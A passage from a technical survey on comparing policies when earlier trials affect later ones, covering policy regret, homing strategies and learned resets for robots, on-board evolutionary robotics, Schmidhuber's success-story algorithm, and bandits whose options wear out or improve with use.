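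*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) added a convergence rate, which the original guarantees lacked. Its method also runs experts for longer stretches over time, and it can handle an infinite list of experts, even one that contains every computer program. The average shortfall against an expert's actual record shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/10}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. At that rate, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. Other settings bring the rate close to $T^{-1/3}$, which still requires about a thousand times as many.

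The stays also grow very slowly. In the version with the slower rate, stay number $t$ lasts $t^{1/16}$ rounds, rounded down. Stays last one round until number 65,536, when they increase to two, and they reach three only at about number 43 million. Poland and Hutter consider the method too defensive for most practical uses. At selection 10,000 it still explores 10% of the time, even if it has long been clear which experts are bad.

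They also describe an environment in which the method fails although recovery is always possible. One action leads to a state with the worst possible payoff, and a searcher who is in that state at time $t$ can leave only by choosing the other action $t$ times in a row. Exploration interrupts these attempts so often that the searcher almost surely ends up stuck.

Running each candidate for longer has mixed results against opponents who learn. Poland and Hutter ran simulations of "chicken", a game in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Their method learned to defect against any opponent who gives in after a fixed number of defections, however large the number. Against AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns faster, it settled for cooperating while AIXI defected. But AIXI did not learn to defect against the stubborn opponents. Poland and Hutter doubt that any single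 balance between exploring and exploiting is best for all opponents.

### When memory is long or its length unknown

Recent methods reach lower regret by assuming more about the environment. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* assumes that the opponent follows a fixed rule and responds smoothly to changes in policy, and that the searcher has a set of models that includes the true one. There is no outside drift, so old data remain useful, and policy regret grows only as $\sqrt T$. The search proceeds in stages, each with a single policy:

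1. Choose the policy with the highest predicted payoff under any model that still fits the data.
2. Run it for $m-1$ trials and discard the results.
3. Run it for up to $2^e$ more trials in stage $e$, and keep the results.
4. End the stage early if the new data contradict the model behind the choice.

The early stop is essential because the method deliberately picks policies that may be excellent but that the searcher knows little about. Without an early stop, a bad policy could run for a large part of the search. Doubling the length of each successive trial, with no way to cut it short, has the same risk.

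The method also works if the opponent's memory fades gradually instead of ending abruptly. If a trial's influence is multiplied by $\gamma$ with each later trial, the searcher discards about $\log(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ trials at each change of policy. For $T$ equal to a million trials, that is about 30 discarded trials if the influence halves each time and about 145 if it falls by a tenth. The main obstacle is that the first step of each stage is computationally intractable in general.

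*Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) takes a similar approach to payoffs that depend on $d$ unknown, fixed numbers. It uses blocks of about $\sqrt{mT/d}$ rounds and treats the first $m$ rounds of each block as lost. For a million rounds with $m=5$ and $d=10$, a block lasts about 707 rounds, compared with 18 under the first mini-batching rule. Long blocks do less harm here because each result gives information about all the options.

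An algorithm can also limit switching without fixed blocks. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) describes an algorithm for bounded memory that may switch options only when its internal probabilities for them change.

Every method needs long trials if an option's effects take time to appear. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) constructs an environment in which every option's average reward is zero until the searcher has used one particular option, unknown to them, $M$ times in a row. With ten options and $M=30$, testing them all takes about 300 rounds, but a searcher who never uses the same option for 30 rounds in a row would learn nothing even after a million rounds.

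Some candidates, such as a dispatch rule that acts on a running count of complaints, have an internal state. If the searcher switches to such a policy halfway through the search, its state may differ from what it would have been had the policy run from the start. *Chasing Ghosts* (2014) points out that the $T^{2/3}$ guarantee covers only candidates without an internal state. For the others, the searcher has to guess the state as well as the policy, or run the policy long enough that its starting state no longer matters.

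A searcher who doesn't know $m$ can check whether the blocks are long enough by comparing the two halves of each one. In the running example with alternating eight-period blocks, A averages 8.5 in the first half and 8 in the second, while B averages 8.5 and then 9. Drift would move both policies' averages in the same direction, so opposite movements suggest carry-over. The second halves alone give the correct gap of 1. If the halves still differ this way after the searcher drops the early periods, the blocks need to be longer. This comparison won't detect effects that build up over many blocks.

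## Comparing candidates in one unbroken run

Long trials give the effects of earlier trials time to fade. In software, a reset removes those effects at once. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that write and edit programs. The models had 128 episodes to improve a policy in each of 16 simulated environments, and every episode began with a reset. The final scoring also relied on resets, because the server ran every finished policy for an environment on the same 32 held-out test cases.

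A taxi firm or a robot working in a building can't be reset between tests. The searcher can imitate a reset with ordinary actions, or start each candidate where the last one stopped and correct for the differences. It can also stop trying to make the starts comparable and judge each change of policy by the rate of reward since that change.

### Homing strategies

A homing strategy is a sequence of ordinary actions that brings the environment close to a common starting condition, whatever came before. A robot that drives left along a corridor until it reaches the end wall is using one. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, proved that every connected environment has a homing strategy, even if the searcher sees only part of what is going on. (Connected means that some way of acting can lead from any state to any other.)

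Candidates usually start from the same probability distribution over states rather than from a single shared state. After a taxi firm has run its usual dispatch rule for a day, each car's exact position is still unpredictable, but the chance of finding ten cars at the airport may no longer depend on last week's experiment. If so, the comparison is fair, because over many trials every candidate gets the same mix of good and bad starts.

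Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be any two probability distributions over the states the environment might be in when homing begins, and let $H(B)$ be the distribution after $k$ homing actions. The strategy has error $\varepsilon$ if

$$\sum_s \big|H(B_1)(s)-H(B_2)(s)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every such pair. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the starting distribution changes a policy's expected average payoff by at most $\varepsilon$.

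Repeating the strategy shrinks the error. The probability that the two distributions share after one run develops identically from then on, so only the remainder can still differ, and the next run shrinks that remainder again. After $\ell$ runs the error is at most $\varepsilon^\ell$, so a crude strategy is good enough to start with. For example, if a 20-step strategy halves the error each time, six runs leave an error of up to 1/64 (1.6%) and seven leave up to 1/128 (0.8%). An error below 1% therefore takes seven runs, or 140 steps per trial.

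In theory the searcher can home without knowing anything about the environment by acting at random, as long as the environment is connected. A random sequence of actions has some chance of following the route from any state to any other, so the environment's past gradually stops mattering. The only obstacle is an environment that cycles with a fixed period. For example, a machine that switches between two states at every action is back in its starting state after 20 actions, so a random walk of exactly 20 steps does not erase its past.

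Even-Dar and colleagues avoid this problem by adding fictitious "stay" actions, which the searcher may draw at any point instead of a real action. If the environment doesn't allow pauses, the searcher skips that turn and draws again, so the number of real actions is random. In the two-state machine, one draw with equal chances of "stay" and a real action makes both states equally likely, wherever the machine began. Skipped turns take no time, so a strategy with "stay" actions needs at most 140 real steps in the example above, and usually fewer.

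Random walks can be very slow, though. In a corridor of 100 rooms, a robot that steps left or right at random needs thousands of steps before its position barely depends on where it started, while driving left brings it to the end room in at most 99. The proof also shows that a suitable $k$ exists but doesn't give its size. The search algorithm below takes a working homing strategy as input, so the searcher has to supply one from knowledge of the system. For the taxi firm, that would probably be a period of running its usual dispatch rule, which is also much cheaper than dispatching cars at random.

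### Searching with a homing strategy

The policy search algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues works in phases. Phase $t$ goes as follows:

1. Test every policy whose decisions depend on the last $t$ observations at most. Run it for $t$ steps, then home until the error is below $1/t$. Repeat this often enough to average out the noise.
2. Take the policy with the highest average and use it for $t$ steps at a time, homing after each run. Continue until this has taken about $t$ times as long as everything before it and the next round of tests combined.
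3. Go on to phase $t+1$.

Homing never stops, even when the searcher is only using the best policy found so far, because its score holds only for the first $t$ steps after homing. But the trials lengthen faster than the homing does. With the 20-step strategy, the shares are:

| Steps per trial | Error allowed | Homing steps | Share of time spent homing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 140 | 58% |
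| 1,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 280 | 3% |

Even-Dar and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the search's average payoff converges to the best possible long-run average in any connected environment. As far as they knew, nobody had previously proved even this for environments the searcher can only partly observe.

The full algorithm is unusable because the number of policies grows too quickly with the length of the trial. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a trial of $t$ steps has $2^{2^t-1}$ policies, which is 128 for three steps, 32,768 for four and about two billion for five.

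A second algorithm avoids testing each policy separately. It acts at random for $t$ steps, homes, and repeats, counting how often each observation follows each history. From these counts it can calculate how well any policy would have done. The time needed is exponential in the number of steps before the best policy's value becomes apparent, and doesn't depend on the number of hidden states. This is far better than before, but still enormous. With two actions and two observations, the number of random trials in the proof grows as $4^{4t}$, which is about a trillion at five steps.

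Someone with a short list of candidates can use only the homing. Testing five candidates for 30 trials each, with 100 steps and another 140 steps of homing per trial, takes 36,000 steps.

The searcher must decide whether to count the payoffs during homing. As in a washout, the harm that a candidate leaves behind lowers these payoffs, so ignoring them can favour the wrong policy. In the running example, one period of B is a perfect homing strategy. One-period trials alone put A ahead by 10 to 9, but counting the homing period gives A $10+7=17$ and B $9+9=18$. This order is correct because A's total now includes the effect of the harm it caused.

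Longer trials do not fully solve the problem if the list includes policies that change course partway. A policy that runs B until the last period and then switches to A averages $9+1/t$, so it beats B at any trial length. But the switch lowers the payoff in the unscored homing period by 2, so the policy earns 1 less than B over the whole cycle. Trials grow longer in Even-Dar and colleagues' algorithm, so this error vanishes in the long run, but a searcher with fixed-length trials should count the homing payoffs.

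### Learned resets

Robots that handle objects need a more deliberate kind of homing, because a random walk is unlikely to put a dropped cup back on its shelf. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had a robot learn two policies together, one to do the task and one to undo it. The robot estimates how well the second policy can get back from each situation, and if the estimate falls too low, it abandons the attempt before doing something it can't reverse. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets.

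Another approach is to pair tasks that undo each other. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) report that Gupta and colleagues trained a robot hand this way for more than 60 hours without a human reset. Telrandhe and Sharma used a much cheaper robot arm, which alternated between moving a cube from a taped square to a tray and moving it back.

The first difficulty was that each attempt in the loop began wherever the arm had last stopped. The policy for placing the cube had learned only from demonstrations that began in one home position, so although it worked at the first attempt when run alone, it failed five times out of five in the loop. Telrandhe and Sharma added a return to the home position, which takes about five seconds, and this kind of failure disappeared.

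The fix reset the arm but not the cube. The placing policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when people positioned the cube by hand, but in 28 of 47 trials in the loop. A policy's score from hand-arranged starts can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do in continuous use.

About a quarter of the 51 minutes of robot time went on returning to the home position and checking where the cube was. People stepped in 11 times, partly to set up the cube at the start of a session. Telrandhe and Sharma also sorted the attempts by what came before them. Placing attempts made straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as overall, so there was no sign that failures caused further failures. With 13 cases, though, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

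Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, argue against restoring the scene at all. They point out that a robot that could tidy up after any failure might already have most of the skill it was supposed to learn. Their system looks at the scene the last attempt left and picks a task that is possible from there, giving priority to tasks with low success rates over the last 20 attempts. In one six-hour run it made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, mostly when an object had been dropped in an awkward position. Over five runs, average success on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%.

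This works well for practice but makes comparison harder, because the tasks and starting scenes keep changing with the robot's performance. Fang and colleagues therefore measured progress in separate evaluations, in which the robot attempted each task 20 times and people judged the results. The eight tasks formed four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so succeeding at one usually left the scene ready for the other.

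Learned resets fail when there is no way back. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated tasks whose irreversibility could be adjusted. In one of them, a robot arm pushed an object around a table, and a fall from the table was permanent. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Adding a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, reduced that share to zero, even though objects went over the edge just as often. The lack of a way back was therefore responsible, rather than the difficulty of working near the edge.

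In a simpler task, a moving point had to pass a region that pulled it inwards. At the hardest setting, the pull was too strong to escape over a wide area, and the method from *Leave no Trace* got trapped in nearly every run. With a weaker pull over the same area, the method never got trapped.

Small risks add up in an unbroken run. If each step has a 0.1% chance of ending in a trap, a searcher has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance for 5,000. Resetting the environment after each episode keeps the risks from adding up this way.

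Shaik and Venkataraman identify traps by saving the simulator's state, trying various ways back and then restoring the saved state. The labels may overstate irreversibility, because the search labels a recoverable state as a trap if it overlooks a way back. Shaik and Venkataraman, however, describe the labels as a lower bound on irreversibility. The problem matters little for the moving point, where the strength of the pull determines whether the point can get back, but it could matter in tasks with many possible ways back.

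By late 2026, learned resets could keep a robot practising for hours, with some human help, on tasks that are easy to undo, but it was still necessary to know in advance which mistakes are permanent.

### Evolution on board a working robot

Evolutionary searches usually score each controller in a simulator or have someone put the robot back at its starting point between trials. Montanier and Bredeche (2009), in *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics*, instead ran the search on the robot's own processor while the robot drove. Each controller started wherever the previous one had left the robot, which might be in open space or facing a corner.

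Their algorithm extends an earlier one that keeps just two controllers, a champion and a challenger. The challenger is a copy of the champion with random changes. If it scores higher, it becomes the champion. If not, the typical size of the changes doubles for the next challenger, so the search gradually widens. The changes become small again as soon as a challenger wins.

To reduce the influence of the starting position, each controller first drives the robot for a while without being scored. This recovery period resembles the analytic washout in medical trials, but here the controller itself has to move the robot out of a bad starting position. A controller that can't get out of a corner in that time will still score badly. The searcher may want this, since such a controller would also get stuck in normal use, but the score then depends partly on where the previous controller left the robot.

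The algorithm also rescores the champion from time to time. Without this, the champion's score would increasingly reflect luck. Suppose 100 controllers are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 above their true average, and a new controller would need similar luck to beat it. In one of Montanier and Bredeche's runs, a controller became champion at trial 126 with a lucky score. It scored lower when retested at trial 132, and another controller soon replaced it.

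The new score overwrites the old one, so a champion needs to do well from most starting positions to keep its place. However, a good champion can still lose its place after a single unlucky start.

A champion may also be good enough to block the search. In one run of the original algorithm, the same champion stayed in place from trial 180 to trial 538 and survived 64 re-scorings. Montanier and Bredeche's extension saves a champion that has survived seven re-scorings and starts again from a random controller. The published pseudocode doesn't reset the count of re-scorings when a new champion takes over, so it triggers restarts too early. Adding a line that sets the count back to zero at each change of champion corrects this.

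They compared the two versions in a simulated maze, with 14 runs of 600 trials each. The longer account in *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics* (Montanier and Bredeche, 2011) reports that the restarting version produced 2,158 champions, 28% more than the original's 1,691. This gave a wider choice of controllers, but the best ones from each version performed about equally well when tested from six fixed starting positions.

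On a real four-wheeled robot, the search ran for an hour and ten minutes without human help. Each trial had seven unscored seconds for recovery and seven scored seconds, which left time for about 300 trials. The best controllers drove fast and avoided walls. The task was easy and carried little risk of lasting damage, and there was only one run on the real robot.

Karafotias, Haasdijk and Eiben (2011), in *An Algorithm for Distributed On-line, On-board Evolutionary Robotics*, tested a related algorithm on ten simulated robots, varying how often it repeated old trials instead of trying something new. It kept a population of 6 to 14 controllers on each robot and combined old and new scores in a moving average, which reduces the effect of one unlucky start. The researchers tried 27 combinations of settings on each of three tasks, with 20%, 40% or 60% of trials used for re-scoring. Of the 16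 combinations the paper lists as best or nearly as good, 15 used 40% or 60%. Most also used the shortest trials available. At least for these tasks, several short trials from different starting positions seem to have been more useful than one long trial.

In their other algorithm, each robot carried one controller and exchanged parts of it with the other robots. It had no separate re-scoring, and most of its good settings let a controller run for much longer before it could be replaced or copied. Longer trials may have made up for the lack of repeats. They were also more practical, because ten robots tested ten members of the same population at once.

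Karafotias and colleagues judge a search by the robots' average performance over time, rather than by the best controller found. A robot that keeps trying poor challengers has a low average, however good its champion is. Frequent re-scoring also helps the average, because the robot spends those trials running controllers that have already done well.

Silva, Correia and Lyhne Christensen (2017), in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, combined on-board evolution with a simple homing strategy. In two of their three tasks, each robot drove at random for five seconds before a controller took over for 25 seconds of scoring. An hour allowed 120 trials, enough to find capable controllers for every task. The random drive makes the starting positions more alike without requiring each candidate to recover from where its predecessor left the robot. Five seconds may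 be too short to remove the predecessor's influence, even in an arena one metre across. A searcher could check this by comparing a controller's scores after predecessors that tend to leave the robot in different places.

### The success-story algorithm

Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm treats the whole search as a single run and keeps a policy change only if rewards have come in faster since the change. It does not give candidates comparable starts. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the algorithm in detail.

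The algorithm keeps its records on a stack, a list where entries can only go on or come off at the top. Before each change, the searcher puts a copy of the affected parts of the policy on the stack. At occasional checkpoints it also adds a tag that records the time $t$ and the total reward so far, $R(t)$. Each checkpoint runs as follows:

1. Find the latest tag, from time $t'$, and the one before it, from time $t''$. If there is no earlier tag, use $t''=0$.
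2. Test whether the average reward since $t'$ is higher than the average since $t''$:

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'}>\frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}.$$

3. If it is, keep the changes, add a tag for the present and carry on.
4. If it isn't, use the saved copies to restore the policy as it was at $t'$, remove that tag and go back to step 1.

Suppose the searcher changed the policy just after checkpoints at times 100 and 200, and the total rewards at times 100, 200 and 300 are 10, 40 and 60. At time 300, the average reward since time 200 is $20/100=0.2$, which is lower than the average since time 100, $50/200=0.25$, so the searcher undoes the later change. The average since time 100 is higher than the average since the beginning, $60/300=0.2$, so the searcher keeps the earlier change.

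The test in effect compares the rewards per step before and after $t'$. Rewards averaged 0.3 per step between times 100 and 200 but only 0.2 afterwards, so the change at 200 looks harmful. The change at 100 gets credit for everything earned since, including rewards that later changes made possible. This is deliberate, because an early change may be useful mainly as preparation for later ones. Later checkpoints repeat the test on surviving changes, so any of them can still fail.

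The algorithm handles the running example correctly if the checkpoint isn't too early. When the searcher changes from B to A, the first period yields 10, which is above the earlier average of 9. After two periods the average falls to 9, and it keeps falling towards 8, so the searcher undoes the change at any later checkpoint. The searcher doesn't need to know how long carry-over lasts, because A runs long enough for the harm it causes to lower its own average.

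### The 1997 experiments

The first test of the algorithm used a simulated maze with up to seven goals. The learner searched for short programs that led to each goal, trying likely and fast ones first, and then raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. This made similar programs easier to find, but it could also make the learner too attached to an old solution. There were 40 rounds, and a harder goal joined the set after every ten. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the learner with and without the success-story algorithm, using the best learning rate for each:

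| Experience kept when the goals changed | Steps without undoing | Steps with undoing | Changes left without undoing | Changes left with undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 | 377 | 61 |
| All | 1,820,000 | 873,000 | 996 | 63 |

Keeping experience from earlier goals slowed the learner down unless it had the undo step, which made that experience helpful by letting the learner discard what had stopped being useful. The undo step also made the choice of learning rate much less important.

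In the maze, the learner returned to the same starting position before each program, so only its policy carried over between trials. The maze therefore did not test how well the algorithm performs after damage from earlier trials.

In a second experiment, the learner had to write programs that computed increasingly difficult formulas. It solved the hardest one after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would have needed around $10^{17}$. About 200 of its roughly 500,000 policy changes remained at the end. The comparison with random search doesn't show how much undoing changes helped, since the easier formulas also prepared the learner for the hardest one.

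In the most relevant experiment, two agents in one environment had to find keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. Both were learning, so each agent's changes altered the conditions the other faced. Over 130,000 trials, the average time to reach the goal fell by a factor of 60, which shows that the method can work in a reactive environment. But Schmidhuber and colleagues report no run of this task without the undo step, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that step.

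### What undoing a change leaves behind

In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) called the algorithm "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". It is general because it assumes almost nothing about the environment. For the same reason, it doesn't guarantee that the searcher will find the best policy or progress at any particular speed.

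Undoing a change restores the policy but not the environment. Suppose a taxi firm earns 10 a day for 100 days and then raises its fares. It earns 12 a day for the next 50 days, but then many customers leave for good and it earns 5 a day. At a checkpoint on day 180, the average since the rise is 9.4 a day, below the average of 9.7 since the beginning, so the firm goes back to its old fares. The customers stay away, and it still earns 5 a day.

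The lost customers also distort later tests. Suppose the firm introduces a discount that raises its takings from 5 to 7 a day. At the next checkpoint, the algorithm compares 7 with the earlier average of 9.7 and undoes the discount, even though it helped. If the firm kept the old fares instead, its average since day 1 would not fall to 7 until about day 425, and the same discount could pass only after that. A firm that knew about the damage could start a new record on day 180, but the algorithm does not detect when that is necessary.

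A change can also pass the test because of an improvement it didn't cause. If demand rises every December, a useless change made in late November will probably survive the next checkpoint. In a shrinking market, the algorithm may undo even good changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm makes little sense when rewards keep falling whatever the learner does.

Chance causes a similar error, and waiting doesn't remove it. Suppose a change has no effect and payoffs vary around a constant average. The average reward after the change will eventually settle at that constant, but the average from before the change is already fixed. If that earlier average was below the constant, which happens about half the time, the useless change will end up permanently looking like an improvement. A slightly harmful change can be kept for the same reason.

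Schmidhuber and colleagues found no generally good rule for timing checkpoints, because rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them. In the formula and two-agent experiments, they therefore let the learner postpone its own checkpoints. This gives slow improvements time to show, but it also lets a bad policy delay the test that would remove it. When a mistake could be serious, it is safer to give each checkpoint a deadline that the policy cannot change.

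If a searcher suspects that a surviving change succeeded because of luck or a rising market, they can run a switchback experiment, removing and restoring the change at irregular intervals. They can also compare the results with those of a similar unit that never adopts the change.

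## Choosing among options that wear out or improve with use

Some options wear out with use, while others improve, as a worker does with practice. To choose between them, a searcher who knows exactly how much reward each option gives now must still predict how further use will change it.

### A good option that starts badly

Suppose a search has 1,000 rounds and two options. The steady option always gives a reward of 0.5. The rising option gives 0.01 on its first use, 0.02 on its second and so on, up to a maximum of 0.9. The rewards have no noise, and neither option changes while unused.

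One standard bandit method tries every option equally often and then stays with the one that has the highest average. After 20 tries each, the steady option averages 0.5 and the rising option 0.105. The searcher therefore drops the rising option and earns about 492 in total, whereas using the rising option throughout would have earned about 860.

Lengthening the test helps only if it becomes much longer. The rising option scores more than 0.5 from its 51st use, but its average includes the early scores and passes 0.5 only at the 101st use. If the searcher tried each option 100 times, it would still choose the wrong one.

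Ordinary regret barely reflects the mistake. It is about 8, the reward lost by trying the rising option at all, because that option would not have yielded more than 0.21 in any single round. Policy regret is 368. *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth) gives a similar example.

A more cautious method alternates the options until their margins of error no longer overlap. Here the margins are so wide that they still overlap after 1,000 rounds, and the searcher earns 660. But this method can still drop an option that improves more slowly. If the search lasts 100,000 rounds and the rising option gains only 0.0001 per use, the searcher drops it after about 400 uses, when it averages 0.02. The searcher then earns about 49,800 in total, compared with 85,950 for using the rising option throughout.

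### Why methods for drifting environments mislead

The usual repairs for a changing environment make the searcher forget. Discounting gives older scores less weight, and a sliding window ignores scores from before the last so many rounds. A third approach sets a budget for total change,

$$V_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i|\mu_i(t+1)-\mu_i(t)|,$$

where $\mu_i(t)$ is option $i$'s mean payoff in round $t$. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards* (2014) is the source of this approach, which restarts the bandit method EXP3 at intervals that depend on the budget.

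Discounting and windows work against drift. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) cites regret for these methods of order $\sqrt T$ when the searcher knows the number of sudden changes, and $T^{2/3}$ when the searcher knows $V_T$.

In the example, though, the searcher's data are current. Discounting can at best replace the rising option's average of 0.105 with its latest score of 0.20, which is accurate but still below 0.5. The budget doesn't help either, because once the searcher drops the rising option, no payoff changes and the steady option is the better choice in every remaining round. The method can therefore satisfy its guarantee while losing more than 40% of the possible reward.

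A sliding window does lead to new trials, because the searcher eventually runs out of recent data on the rising option. Suppose the window covers 100 rounds and the searcher tries the option once each time its scores expire. That allows only nine more uses before the search ends, and the last yields 0.29. It would take more than 3,100 rounds for the option to beat the steady one. With a window of ten rounds, it would do so before round 400, but the searcher can't know that ten is the right length without knowing how fast the option improves.

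Windowed methods can still do well in practice. Metelli and colleagues tested several methods on 15 rising options over 200,000 rounds, and a sliding-window method finished with the lowest regret, ahead of their own method. They then built a test in which the better option could be identified only after very many uses. Their method pulled ahead after about 20,000 rounds, while the sliding-window method began to react only at around 100,000.

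### When the searcher knows how each option changes

If the searcher knows the rules by which options change, the problem becomes one of planning. The classic result, due to Gittins and Jones, assumes that an option changes only when used and that future payoffs count for less, by a factor $\beta$ per round. Each option then has an index,

$$G=\max_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\right]},$$

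where $r_t$ is the payoff after $t$ more uses and $\tau$ is the time at which the searcher stops using the option. The index is the best discounted average that the option can earn over any stretch of use starting now. Always using the option with the highest index is optimal.

With $\beta=0.99$, the rising option starts with an index of 0.60 and the steady one with 0.50, so the searcher uses the rising option from the first round. With $\beta=0.98$, the rising option's index is only 0.42, and the searcher never uses it because the higher payoffs come too late.

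The searcher can calculate the index for each option separately, which greatly reduces the work. Ten options with ten states each have ten billion joint states but only 100 separate ones. The result also covers options with fixed but unknown payoffs, if an option's "state" is what the searcher believes about it. Those beliefs change only when the searcher tries that option.

Peter Whittle extended the model to options that also change at rest. His index for an option is the payment for resting it that would make the searcher indifferent between resting it and using it. The index requires that raising the payment never turns resting from the better choice into the worse one. *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) develops a way to check this condition when an option's state can be any number in an interval.

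Whittle's rule is usually an approximation. Niño-Mora (2023) explains in the review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* that the exact problem is computationally intractable in general, even when nothing is random. Whittle conjectured that the rule becomes nearly optimal when there are very many options and the searcher uses a fixed share of them at a time. Later work established this under further conditions.

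### Options that wear out

Options whose payoffs can only fall with use are the easiest case for a searcher who doesn't know the rules. The best policy is greedy, choosing the option with the highest immediate payoff in each round, because an option's payoff doesn't fall while it goes unused.

Heidari and colleagues give a simple method for payoffs that decay without noise. The searcher tries every option once and then always uses the one whose latest payoff was highest. The searcher does worse than someone who knows the payoffs in advance only because discovering a drop means using the option once too often. With payoffs between 0 and 1, policy regret is therefore at most the number of options, however long the search.

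A single noisy score is not reliable enough. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, average the last $M$ scores of each option and use the option with the highest average. The window counts uses of the option rather than rounds of the search, so the searcher keeps its scores for an option while that option is unused and therefore unchanged. Policy regret grows as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, where $K$ is the number of options and $T$ is the number of rounds.

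In one of their simulations, the first option always paid 0.5 on average, while the second paid 1 for 7,500 uses and then 0.4. Averaging all past scores fails here because the second option's average would take another 37,500 uses to fall below 0.5, and the search lasted only 30,000 rounds. In all 100 runs, the new method had less regret than a standard confidence-bound method, a discounted one and one with an ordinary sliding window.

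*Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* improved the rate by comparing averages over several windows of increasing length instead of a single one. If no single use lowers a payoff by more than a fixed amount, policy regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, the same rate as for options that never change. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret with ten options ($K$) and a million rounds ($T$) is about 3,200, compared with 21,500 at the earlier rate.

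The greedy rule fails when some options decay with use and others with time. Suppose a streaming service can play music, which gives a reward of 0.6 per play until the listener tires of it after 500 plays, or election coverage, which gives 0.5 per play until the election at round 500. Both give nothing afterwards. A greedy searcher plays music for the first 500 rounds, when the coverage still has value, and earns 300 in total. Playing the coverage first and then the music earns 550.

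A searcher who doesn't know whether the music will wear out can't reliably avoid this kind of loss. Each early round of election coverage loses 0.1 if the music never wears out, and each early round of music loses 0.5 if it does. Whatever the searcher does, the expected loss is at least 41 in one of these cases, and it grows in proportion to the length of the search. Seznec and colleagues prove that no learning method can handle every such mixture, although a single method can handle either kind of decay alone.

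### Options that improve

When all payoffs can only rise with use, the best plan is to use one option throughout. Dividing the time between good options can greatly reduce the total payoff, even if the options are identical. For example, if each of two options has a payoff of 0.001 times the number of times it has been used, using one for 1,000 rounds earns about 500, while using each for 500 rounds earns about 250.

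Finding the right option requires some limit on how options can improve. Metelli and colleagues proved that without such a limit, every method can have policy regret proportional to $T$. An option that has long given a reward of 0.2 may start improving tomorrow or may never improve, and its past rewards would be the same in both cases.

The usual assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that each use adds no more than the one before. This lets the searcher put limits on an option's future. At worst, it never improves again. At best, it keeps improving at its latest rate. Heidari and colleagues use these limits as follows:

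1. Use every remaining option once.
2. For each, calculate the lowest and highest total it could earn if used for the whole search.
3. Drop any option whose highest possible total is below another's lowest.
4. Repeat until one option is left, and use it for the rest of the search.

In the example, the searcher drops the steady option after 52 uses of each, because the rising option is then certain to earn at least 507, more than the steady option's 500. The search earns 839 in total. In general, policy regret is at most the number of options times the number of uses needed to tell the best option from the others, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

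Metelli and colleagues instead ask what each option might pay by now if the searcher had used it in every round so far. After $n$ uses, the estimate for round $t$ is

$$\mu(n)+(t-n)\big(\mu(n)-\mu(n-1)\big),$$

and the searcher uses the option with the highest estimate. A neglected option's estimate keeps growing if it was still improving when last used, so the searcher returns to it. In the example this happens at round 51.

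*Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (Amichay and Mansour, 2025) assumes that each option's payoff changes linearly with use. The searcher averages the payoffs in each half of an option's trials, draws a line through the two averages, and commits to the option with the highest projected total. With 20 trials per option, the rising option's halves average 0.055 and 0.155, so its slope is 0.01 per use. After the same 40 trials as before, the searcher now commits to the rising option and earns a total of 852 instead of 492.

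That success is partly luck, because the rising option doesn't follow a straight line for ever. The table also shows what happens if it stops improving at 0.4:

| Method | Total if it rises to 0.9 | Total if it stops at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady option throughout | 500 | 500 |
| Rising option throughout | 860 | 392 |
| 20 tries each, then the higher average | 492 | 492 |
| Alternate until the margins separate | 660 | 442 |
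| 20 tries each, then the higher projected line | 852 | 394 |
| Heidari and colleagues' limits | 839 | 488 |
| Metelli and colleagues' estimate | 841 | 488 |

The last two methods give up a little in the good case to avoid a large loss in the bad one. They keep checking whether the improvement continues, while the straight-line method commits after 40 rounds.

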